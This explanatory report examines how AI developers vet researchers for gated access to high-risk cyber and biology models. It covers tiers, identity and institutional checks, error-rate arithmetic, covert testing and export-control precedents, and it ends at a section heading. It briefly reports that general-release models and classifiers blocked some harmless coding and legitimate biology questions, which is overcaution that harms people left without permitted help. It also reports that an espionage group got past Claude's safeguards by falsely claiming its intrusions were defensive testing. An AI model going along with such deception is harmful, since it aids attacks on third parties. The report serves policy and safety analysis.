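# How well researcher vetting restricts access to dangerous AI models

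## What are gated model previews, and how do developers decide who gets in?

A gated model preview is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safety blocks, that its developer releases only to people and organisations it has approved. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest American AI developers, both built such programmes in 2026, for models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and for models that help with biological research. The companies mostly call this "trusted access". The term "gated access" is more neutral and also covers cases where a government approves applicants. Vetting means the checks that the developer or the government makes on an applicant before granting access.

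### Why a developer restricts a model

Much security work is dual-use, meaning that the same skills serve defence and attack. An engineer repairing a flaw has to find it first, and often has to build a working attack (an exploit) to prove that the flaw is serious and that the repair holds. An intruder needs the same flaw and exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request reads the same whether the user plans to patch the program or break into it, so a developer that judges requests alone will turn away honest engineers, help some attackers, or do both.

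In August 2026, Anthropic's general-release Claude Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development because of their potential for harm, according to the company's *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic was then working with the US government to set up a separate access programme for life scientists.

Developers rely on blocking to limit what ordinary customers can do. Classifiers, which are automated filters on what users ask and what the model produces, stop most security work on Anthropic's generally available models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that they still catch some harmless coding. Gated access relaxes these filters for approved users but does not remove all of them. Anthropic's July guidance, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, separated prohibited uses, such as writing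 ransomware, from high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approval lifted only the blocks on dual uses.

Successful applicants often get the same model with fewer interruptions. Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted users and sells Claude Fable 5.2 generally, but the two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI took a similar approach in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained mainly to refuse less. In a small demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asked for a working exploit of a published vulnerability. Default GPT-5.5 declined, but GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one. When the user asked to run the exploit against a live target, GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

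GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, is a bigger step because it is much more capable as well as more permissive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports, from the company's announcement, that the model produced working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research tooling. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability Critical under its own risk framework, up from High for its predecessor. Approving the wrong person for a model like this would presumably do more harm than doing so for a mainline model that only refuses less.

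A developer can also avoid part of the problem by selling a model's results instead of access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is highest when users interact directly with the model and can try to steer it. The company's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos in the background on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This works for scanning and patching, but it does little for penetration testers, who attack clients' systems with permission and need to direct the model step by step. Vetting exists largely for users who need that kind of direct access.

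### From application to withdrawal

A gate has five steps: application, check, grant, monitoring and withdrawal. The steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's gate for security work, whose current rules are in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

An organisation's administrator (or, for the lowest tier, an individual) applies through a web portal, describes the work and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic checks the applicant's identity and reviews any further evidence the tier requires. If it approves the application, it issues a grant, which on most business products takes effect only once the administrator assigns it to particular workspaces or staff roles. OpenAI's process is much the same, and its reduced refusals stay off until the customer turns them on.

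Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse once they start using the model, with exemptions for some organisations. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time. Vetting therefore doesn't have to catch every unsuitable applicant, at least in principle, because a developer may still notice its mistake later.

### What each kind of vetting can establish

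An applicant claims that their identity is real, that they work for the organisation on the form, that their work is legitimate and agreed to by whoever owns the systems involved, and that nobody else will get hold of their access. No single check covers all of these claims.

**Self-attestation** is the applicant's own statement about identity, purpose or safeguards, accepted without independent proof. On its own, it shows only that the applicant was willing to sign, but it does give the developer legal recourse if the statement is false. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, false information on the form is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI may cut off access without a refund and pursue other remedies. A pharmaceutical company with assets and a reputation has much more reason to take those consequences seriously than someone already planning a crime.

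An **identity check** compares a person with a government document, or an organisation with a business register. It supports the three vetting designs but is seldom enough alone. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical check. The applicant presents a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. A pass is evidence that the document belongs to the person at the camera and that the company exists. It doesn't show where the person works, since Anthropic does not accept employee badges or student cards, or what they want the model for. The check is mainly useful for other steps, because it provides a reliable name for a records search and can help a developer ban a person rather than just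 an email address.

An **institutional check** confirms that the applicant is, or belongs to, a recognised organisation, such as a laboratory or testing firm. It establishes that the organisation exists, is known in its field and does roughly the work it describes. It does not test the intentions of the people inside, and this gap can be wide because an approved organisation decides who uses the access. Anthropic lets administrators add users without a new application, though at its two upper tiers they may add only members of the team named in the original application. On its Team plan, access at the lowest tier extends to every user in the organisation.

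**Background screening** is a search of criminal, immigration, security or other records for reasons to refuse a person. Because it tests only for a known history, it provides no information about a person whose record is clean, and only indirect evidence of what anyone will do next.

These designs can produce two kinds of error. A false acceptance is approving an applicant who would misuse access, and a false rejection is refusing one who would use it properly. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of false rejections in its July guidance, where it told applicants that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". How often either error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of all applicants who would misuse access, which nobody can determine from an application form. Diversion is a separate failure in which the developer approves a suitable applicant, but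 access then passes to someone it never approved, through sharing, sale or theft. The most direct way to look for false acceptances is a covert test, an authorised trial in which investigators pose as applicants or buyers to see whether the checks stop them.

### How the programmes developed

OpenAI opened its programme first. On February 5, 2026, it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. It described the pilot as a framework based on identity and trust. Teams that wanted even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

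On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave only a small group of organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The group included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026). The aim was to give defenders of widely used software time to find and fix flaws before comparable models became generally available or reached attackers.

Anthropic was choosing institutions one at a time that month. About 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI was trying to build a check that many strangers could pass, and was planning to extend Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI also added tiers, with stronger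 verification unlocking more access, and put a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in the top tier.

The two approaches have since moved closer together. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company then split its strongest model into two versions, Fable 5 for general sale with heavy blocks and Mythos 5 for vetted users. By then, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported, organisations had spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was working on a formal application process. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 over the summer.

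Anthropic already had such a process, the Cyber Verification Program, for its less powerful models. It had a single level of access, which reduced the blocks on the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic rebuilt the program with three tiers and added Mythos. Glasswing members were to move to the highest tier without new approval for the models they already used, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

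OpenAI made Trusted Access part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. In August it split Daybreak into two tiers and gave the higher one a more advanced security model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). The tiers are called Blue and Red, after the security industry's names for defenders and for people who simulate attackers. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which required separate approval.

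### Anthropic's rules in December 2026

All three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic unblocks a wider range of work at higher tiers but requires more evidence. It forbids some uses at every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and confirming that reported vulnerabilities are real. It is the only tier open to individuals, such as independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other companies' products for a reward. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a description of their security work. Organisations also go through a business check and attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login)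 and replace their API keys, the credentials software uses to access the model, at least every seven days. Tighter security terms take effect on December 15. In April only about 40 organisations had access to a Mythos model. Eight months later, individual researchers can apply for access to one, though this tier still blocks offensive work.

Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and it allows up to 75 users. It unlocks penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Here Anthropic asks for documents, and the list depends on the kind of applicant:

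- A security or testing firm needs one item in its own name. It can be a listing as an authority that assigns CVE numbers (the standard catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities), a recent credit for finding such a vulnerability, full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recognised testing accreditation.
- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a redacted contract or report, or a client reference, from the past twelve months.
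- A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old. It names its lead and gives its approximate headcount. It also shows the team's skill through certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
- A government team meets the same requirements as an in-house team, apart from the proof of a security programme.

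Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

It helps to sort these requirements by whether Anthropic can confirm them or has to take the applicant's word. Identity documents, business registrations, accreditations, certificates and vulnerability credits all have an issuer outside the applicant's control, and the company tells applicants to send links that it can check independently, warning that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile will usually not do. A redacted test report is weaker evidence, since the applicant wrote it. Most of the security controls rest on attestation. For the two upper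 tiers the list includes phishing-resistant login, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. (The software does enforce part of this. A workspace on Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements.)

At the Red Team tier, an in-house or government red team attests that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. That approval separates a penetration test from a break-in, and Anthropic relies on the applicant's statement as evidence of it at entry. This is understandable, because a busy team runs many tests and Anthropic could hardly inspect every permission letter. But the documents therefore mostly show the applicant's competence and standing, and Anthropic has to trust the institution to ensure that each attack is authorized.

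Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use the model for client work must apply separately for each service, and Anthropic is not yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

### OpenAI's rules in December 2026

Daybreak Blue is open to companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over. It reduces refusals on several mainline models for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. It is limited to approved business and enterprise organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals. Only Red relaxes the standard blocks on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model.

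A Red organisation qualifies automatically for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber but needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies the required security setup before the model will run. A purchase or commercial contract does not guarantee access to any part of Daybreak, and customers may not pass their access on to their own clients.

OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about the evidence it wants from applicants. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities, its planned defensive work and "verification or trust information", and it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. It does not list accreditations or certificates it would accept. Applicants to Anthropic's Red Team tier can therefore work out beforehand roughly whether they qualify, whereas applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak Red largely can't. The published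 rules don't show whether OpenAI's reviewers are stricter or laxer as a result.

At least one past requirement treated individuals and organisations differently. From June 1, individual members with access to OpenAI's most permissive security models had to turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their login system already resisted phishing.

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life-sciences research. The company's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of restricted access. The Discovery tier supports everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires its own review, and only a limited set of organisations in that tier have the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Applicants are either organisations with a business agreement or academic laboratories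 at US universities, where the head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies. A university email address is not enough, because one laboratory's approval does not extend to the rest of the university.

OpenAI uses its *Request access* form to look for legitimate research with a public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. Applicants certify that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, then go through a government ID check and supply basic business information.

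Organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models for biological work apply through Trusted Access for Biology Research. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. They also sign warranties that they have channels for reporting misconduct, a named person who watches for insider threats, and basic insider-risk controls, such as background checks "where appropriate".

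Researchers apply for access to Mythos 5.2's biological capabilities through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work through the Cyber Verification Program does not remove the blocks on biology.

### How real gates combine the designs

The table compares the published entry requirements of these programmes with the designs, and shows the identity check in a separate column. "None listed" means that the developer's published requirements do not mention the item, though the developer may still check it privately.

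| Programme and tier | Self-attestation | Identity check | Institutional check | Background screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Description of work; login and key controls for organisations | Photo ID, possibly a selfie; business registration for organisations | None for individuals; business verification for organisations | None listed |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Security controls; prior authorisation of tests for in-house and government teams | As above | Accreditations, certificates, registry listings or samples of work | Applicant attests to background checks |
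| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices | As above | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Applicant attests to background checks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Intended defensive use | Identity and trust verification | Details of the organisation, where there is one | None listed |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Intended defensive use | Identity and trust verification | Approved businesses and enterprises, with rare exceptions | None listed |
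| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | As Daybreak Red | As Daybreak Red | Daybreak Red approval plus a separate one | None listed |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Certified answers on research, governance and security | Government ID and business information | Organisational verification, or eligibility as a US university laboratory | None listed |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Signed warranties on safeguards | Verifiable identity | Affiliation, authority to apply, fit with the institution's mission | Applicant warrants insider-risk controls, such as background checks |

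Every programme uses self-attestation and some form of identity check. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue rely mainly on these two checks to vet individuals. Developers check an applicant's institution more thoroughly for more permissive models, and the top tiers admit almost no individuals. This suggests that both developers regard an organisation's standing as the best evidence they can get with reasonable effort.

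The background screening column has the least in it. Where screening appears at all, the applicant's organisation does it and tells the developer that it has done so. The developer is relying on the organisation's word, so the value of the screening depends on how thoroughly the organisation searches and what it does with a bad result. The one likely exception is Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in the review, but Anthropic does not specify in its entry rules which records that review draws on or whether it covers individual users.

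## What would it mean for vetting to work?

A developer that calls its vetting effective could mean that the vetting turns away applicants who would misuse the model. It could also mean that nobody uses the model without approval, whether through a colleague's login, a resold account or a stolen key. Or it could mean that vetting reduces harm, with fewer serious break-ins or a lower risk of a biological attack than if the developer had released the model to everyone.

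Vetting can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. A developer might refuse every bad applicant while thieves take over the accounts of good ones. Even vetting that keeps out everyone it should does little to reduce harm if those people can do the same work with another model. Strict vetting can also add to harm, because a hospital security engineer who can't get access will probably find and patch fewer flaws. Refusals are the easiest outcome for a developer to count, but they are weak evidence of whether the wrong people get access or whether vetting reduces harm.

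### Error rates and the base rate

Suppose that N people or organisations apply. The base rate, b, is the share of them who would misuse access. The catch rate, c, is the share of those misusers whom the check refuses. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of everyone else whom it refuses. Then:

- Misusers caught = N × b × c
- False acceptances = N × b × (1 − c)
- False rejections = N × (1 − b) × r
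- False rejections per misuser caught = (r ÷ c) × ((1 − b) ÷ b)

Most of the difficulty comes from b in the last formula. A developer can improve r and c by checking more carefully, but b depends on who applies. When misusers are rare, (1 − b) ÷ b is very large, so even a good check refuses many honest people for each misuser it stops.

It is also hard to tell who "would misuse access", because nobody observes what a refused applicant would have done. Some refusals aren't based on the applicant's intentions. In October Anthropic listed among its considerations the risk that someone could divert a model's capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Refusing an honest company on these grounds counts as a false rejection under the definition used here,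 although it might still prevent diversion.

### A worked example

A hypothetical vetting programme has 10,000 applicants, 10 of whom would misuse access. That scale is realistic for a programme as broad as the one in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The check catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly refuses 5% of the other applicants. Both rates are invented for illustration.

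The check catches eight of the ten misusers and lets in the other two. It also refuses 5% of the 9,990 honest applicants, or about 500 people, roughly 62 for each misuser caught. Fewer than 2% of those refused would have misused the model, so a refusal alone doesn't show that an applicant is likely to be a misuser.

The check is still useful because it lowers the share of misusers from one in 1,000 among all applicants to about one in 4,700 among the roughly 9,492 whom the developer approves.

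If each approval covers one account and 0.1% of approved accounts are diverted each year, diversion adds about nine compromised accounts a year, compared with two false acceptances. A perfect application check would remove only those two, while halving the diversion rate would remove four or five every year. If the two improvements cost about the same, the developer should work on account security first.

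This compares numbers of accounts, not harm. Anyone falsely accepted would by definition misuse the model, while an account thief may only want free use of an expensive product. If fewer than about one in five diverted accounts reach someone who would misuse them, the two false acceptances are again the larger problem, at least in the first year.

### When the conclusion changes

The table changes one assumption at a time. Every row has 10,000 applicants.

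| Assumption changed | Misusers caught | False acceptances | False rejections | False rejections per misuser caught | Accounts diverted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the example above) | 8 | 2 | 500 | 62 | 9 |
| 100 applicants would misuse access | 80 | 20 | 495 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 applicant would misuse access | 0.8 | 0.2 | 500 | 625 | 9 |
| The check catches 50% of misusers | 5 | 5 | 500 | 100 | 9 |
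| The check wrongly refuses 1% | 8 | 2 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| Diversion is 0.019% a year | 8 | 2 | 500 | 62 | 2 |
| Diversion is 2.4% a year | 8 | 2 | 500 | 62 | 229 |

The base rate matters a great deal because, with the other assumptions unchanged, false acceptances outnumber diverted accounts once about 47 of the 10,000 applicants would misuse access. A programme that attracts many criminals should therefore put more into its entry check than one that attracts almost none. At the assumed base rate, the catch rate matters less than one might expect, because even a check that caught no misusers would admit only ten, about as many as the accounts diverted in a year.

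The last two rows use real data on account theft from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers scaled the results up to all accounts. They estimated that over those five months, attackers compromised 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% of accounts without it. At a constant rate, that is about 0.019% and 2.4% a year.

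So the assumed 0.1% lies between the two, and the ranking depends on how well approved users protect their accounts. Theft and false acceptance are about equal if all of them use multi-factor authentication, but theft is far larger without it. An older Microsoft estimate is higher still, at about 0.5% of enterprise accounts compromised every month (The Register, *Enable that MF-ing MFA*, 2020), which would be around 47 accounts a month in the example.

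The 0.019% rate probably underestimates account theft for a gated model. Attackers would presumably try harder to get an account with rare capabilities than an ordinary office login. Meyer and colleagues found that when an attacker already had the password and had tried to use it, multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6% of attacks, so 1.4% succeeded. Multi-factor authentication also doesn't stop users from willingly sharing or selling access. And one approval can cover many people, up to 75 at Anthropic's Red Team tier. With an average of ten users per approval, even the 0.019% rate gives about 18 stolen accounts a year.

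How long a thief keeps access also matters. Anthropic's rule that keys expire within seven days limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, though it doesn't prevent the theft.

Allowing repeat applications shuts out fewer honest applicants but lets in more misusers. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. Suppose everyone refused applies up to three times in total and each review is independent. Only about one honest applicant in the whole pool would then fail all three times, down from 500 with a single application. A misuser with a 20% chance of passing each review would have a 49% chance of passing at least one, so about five of the ten misusers would get in instead of two. Real reviews are not independent, since a reviewer can look up the earlier application and a missing certificate is usually still missing a week later. Still, a developer that measures errors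 per application will understate how many misusers eventually get in and overstate how many honest applicants it shuts out for good.

### The polygraph calculation

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns lie detectors. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee advising the US government imagined screening 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with a test more accurate than the committee thought the polygraph could be in practice.

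If examiners set the test to catch most spies, eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail it, or about 200 loyal employees for each spy. If they set it to avoid false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee called this an "unacceptable choice" for screening staff at the Department of Energy.

The worked example for AI assumes a more accurate check than the committee's hypothetical polygraph. Both catch eight people, but the AI check wrongly refuses 5% of the others, while the polygraph wrongly flags 16%. A developer whose checks were no better than the polygraph would turn away about 1,600 honest applicants.

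The committee separated a test's accuracy from its threshold, the point at which examiners treat a result as a fail. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so only a more accurate test reduces both. Much of what looks like stronger vetting may just be a stricter threshold. Asking for another document helps distinguish misusers from honest applicants only if misusers find it harder to supply. If a small honest firm and a criminal front company are equally unlikely to have the document, the developer refuses more of both.

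The base rate again mattered most. The National Research Council considered a weaker test that catches half of all liars. Someone who fails it has an 81% chance of being guilty if half the people tested are guilty, as among suspects in a criminal case, but only a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is guilty. This suggests that a developer should look hardest at accounts it already has a specific reason to suspect, because the base rate is much higher among them than among new applicants.

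The committee advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph had no such follow-up. Developers are better placed because they can telephone a laboratory or ask for a client reference. In the worked example, a second review might clear 90% of the honest people who had been refused and still stop all eight misusers. If it did, false rejections would fall to about 50, or six for each misuser caught.

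These ratios alone can't show whether a gate is worth having. Refusing 62 honest applicants to stop one misuser may be reasonable if that person could cause a disaster, but excessive if the likely harm is a defaced website. The harm from a wrongful refusal also varies. Someone refused by an AI developer can usually keep using the general model, while an employee who fails a polygraph may lose a career. The National Research Council declined to weigh such harms on a single numerical scale, because the inputs were too weak and reasonable people disagree about the values involved. But it argued that a strict threshold makes more sense when wrongful refusals do little harm and missed threats are very damaging. By that reasoning, a developer should be stricter about access to GPT-6 Cyber than to a mainline model with slightly fewer refusals.

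### Deterrence

Vetting can also work by deterring people from applying. Suppose 30 people would misuse a model if anyone could sign up, but 20 of them give up when they learn they must show a passport. The other ten apply, and the check catches eight. The developer records only eight refusals, but vetting has stopped 28 of the 30 from getting access by signing up. A more intimidating check might stop more misusers while refusing fewer, because fewer would apply.

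A low refusal rate could equally mean that the check is lax. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) discusses this problem in the US government's screening of people who work with dangerous pathogens. The government had refused 192 of 31,349 applications. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. The committee suggested that the screening might be letting risky people through, or that laboratories might have weeded out ineligible candidates before applying on their behalf. It could not tell which was right without knowing how many high-risk people were in the pool. The screening may also have deterred risky people from seeking access. An AI developer with a low refusal rate would have the same trouble choosing between these explanations.

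There is little direct evidence on how much screening deters. The National Research Council thought in 2003 that polygraph tests probably did deter some spies, but said it was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" on what produces the effect. It also pointed out that deterrence depends on what people believe about a test, so an inaccurate test can deter as long as people think it works. That makes deterrence risky to rely on when vetting people for access to AI models, because applicants can compare notes online, and news that a developer approves almost everyone would presumably spread quickly among the people it most wants to deter.

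Trusting a check for its deterrent value can also lead an organisation to neglect other safeguards. Passing the version of the polygraph test with few false alarms lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,240. Yet the committee found that officials widely believed someone who passed was "cleared", and it warned that such confidence could lead agencies to relax other precautions. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it monitored approved users less closely because they had passed vetting.

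Vetting that deters misusers also leads some honest people to abandon their applications, especially if they expect an unfair refusal, and the count of false rejections doesn't include them. A misuser who decides not to apply may buy or steal an approved account instead, in which case the first outcome improves and the second gets worse. Developers could learn a little from how many people abandon an application when the portal asks for identification, but most of those people are probably honest.

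### What a covert test can establish

Application records can't show how many real misusers were given access, because misusers don't identify themselves. A covert test avoids this problem by sending in applicants the developer should refuse. If the developer refuses them all, it is easy to read too much into the result.

Suppose that investigators submit 30 test applications and none succeeds. If the true pass rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. At a pass rate of 10% that chance is about 4%, so vetting that lets in one bad applicant in ten could still produce this result. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper co-written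 by the statistician James Hanley. For 30 trials the limit is 10%. Showing that the pass rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes, which would require many fake companies.

Smaller tests can still be informative. The worked example assumed that 20% of misusers pass. If that were true, 30 straight failures would happen in only about one in 800 such tests, so seeing them would be strong evidence against a rate that high. Even 14 or 15 straight failures would be enough to reject it at the usual 95% standard.

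The 10% figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using such limits in further calculations to be cautious may backfire. An analyst who started by assuming that every pass rate was equally likely would expect a rate of about 3% after 30 failures. Another common starting assumption gives under 2%. The paper recommends using whatever else is known, such as how similar checks have performed, and considering the full range of uncertainty when making the decision. A developer that used 10% might overspend on its entry check and neglect diversion.

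This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attempts. Thirty applications built on the same cover story are closer to one trial than to thirty. Investigators may also have less time and money than a serious attacker, or may avoid illegal methods. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered, and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The same questions apply to a covert test in which no applicant gets through.

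A successful attempt is easier to interpret, because it proves that getting through is possible and can show which check failed. But one success is weak evidence of how often others would get through.

Fake applications by unsuitable people also can't measure how often vetting rejects suitable applicants. To measure that, a developer would need either applications from people it should approve or a second team to re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the first decision.

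## Do signed declarations and identity documents keep the wrong people out?

Self-attestation and identity checks are both much older than AI, and investigators have tested both with fictitious customers.

Signed declarations are common in export control. In the United States, the Commerce Department regulates exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department regulates exports of military equipment. Sellers often ask customers to sign an end-use statement, also called an end-user agreement, certifying what the goods are for and whether the customer plans to export or resell them. The seller can check the statement against what else it knows about the customer and refuse a sale that looks odd. But the customer provides all the information in the statement, so a seller that knows nothing else about the customer cannot check it this way.

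### The 2009 test of American sellers

Kutz's *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (2009) describes how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested these sales between May 2008 and June 2009. Investigators set up a front company with a website, false names and rented mailboxes, then approached American manufacturers and distributors for items that terrorists and foreign governments were known to want.

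The testimony covers 12 cases. The investigators bought goods in ten of them and borrowed two encrypted military radios in another. The last item, an oscilloscope, cost too much, so they got a quote and confirmed with the seller that the sale would have gone through. Their purchases included a high-voltage switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon, a gyro chip that can steer a missile, a night-vision scope and an engine computer from an F-16 fighter. Seven of the items had already come up in criminal cases about illegal exports.

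US law regulated exports but did not require these sellers to investigate domestic buyers. A seller risked liability only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer meant to export the goods or represented a foreign government. Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee that had asked for the test, called the purchases "apparently entirely legal", according to Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009).

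Many sellers made checks anyway. The table groups the 12 cases by the most that the seller asked for.

| What the seller asked for | What the investigators obtained |
|---|---|
| Name, payment and address | Oscilloscope (quote only), data-line receivers, inclinometer, infrared flags |
| Statement of end use | High-voltage switch, accelerometer, gyro chip, power amplifiers |
| Identity document | Radios (on loan), tactical vest |
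| Dealer agreement | Night-vision scope |
| Identity document, end-use statement and a public-records search | F-16 engine computer |

The seller had a statement of end use in five cases, and all five statements were false. The maker of the gyro chip trained its staff on export rules, hired export consultants and warned the buyer that the chip was controlled. It still accepted a falsified agreement, because its procedure for domestic sales did not include confirming what the buyer wrote.

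The F-16 seller did more than any of the others and searched public records for the buyer. The buyer did not exist, but the search raised no suspicion. In a search for reasons to refuse someone, an invented person can easily look like a real one with a clean record.

The Commerce Department also publishes a list of "red flags" for sellers, such as a purchase that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business. The inclinometer's maker told GAO that the undercover order had raised none of them, and GAO agreed. One would expect this when buyers supply the information that sellers check. According to a 2008 indictment, real smugglers had bought inclinometers from the same manufacturer a year earlier and sent them towards Iran.

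GAO chose the goods and the sellers, and the testimony doesn't report how many sellers, if any, turned the front company away, so it can't be used to estimate how often false statements succeed. It also doesn't show how the same companies would have behaved if the law had required them to verify buyers. It does show that an unverified statement doesn't stop someone willing to lie, even when the seller knows the export rules well.

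The investigators then mailed dummy versions of some items abroad, and US officials did not detect them. Officials said they could not search every parcel, and GAO concluded that illegal exports should be stopped at the point of sale. A manufacturer loses track of a chip once it ships, but an AI developer that keeps records of use can still catch a customer who lied.

People also lie about their purpose to AI models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had falsely told Claude that its intrusions were defensive testing by a security firm. The group made this claim to a model rather than a human reviewer, so the case provides little evidence about how a written application would have fared.

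### What a signed statement still does

A false statement can help prosecutors later. In one smuggling case in the GAO testimony, two people arranged to buy the same kind of high-voltage switch for export to Pakistan and falsely indicated that the switches were for medical use. One of them was sentenced to three years in prison in 2005 for breaking export restrictions, not for the lie. But a false account of the purpose presumably makes it harder for a defendant to claim an honest mistake.

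Statements also protect the company that collects them. A seller is liable if it had reason to know about a planned export, and a signed promise not to export is useful evidence that the seller had no such reason. This gives a seller a motive to collect statements whether or not they are true. An AI developer could do the same, especially if its form exists mainly to show regulators that it asked.

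Stated terms also make it easier to withdraw access. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its usage policy's rules on cyberattacks. A developer can enforce terms like these without going to court or proving what a user intended at sign-up, but it has to notice the misuse first.

There is less evidence that signing a statement deters people. Britain's company register, as it stood in early 2022, is a discouraging example. The law required a company's real owners to declare themselves, but they did not yet have to provide proof. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. The legal duty did not deter even these people, whose entries were obviously false. It may well deter a respectable company with more to lose, but such a company is also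 less likely to misuse a model.

### What a document and a selfie prove

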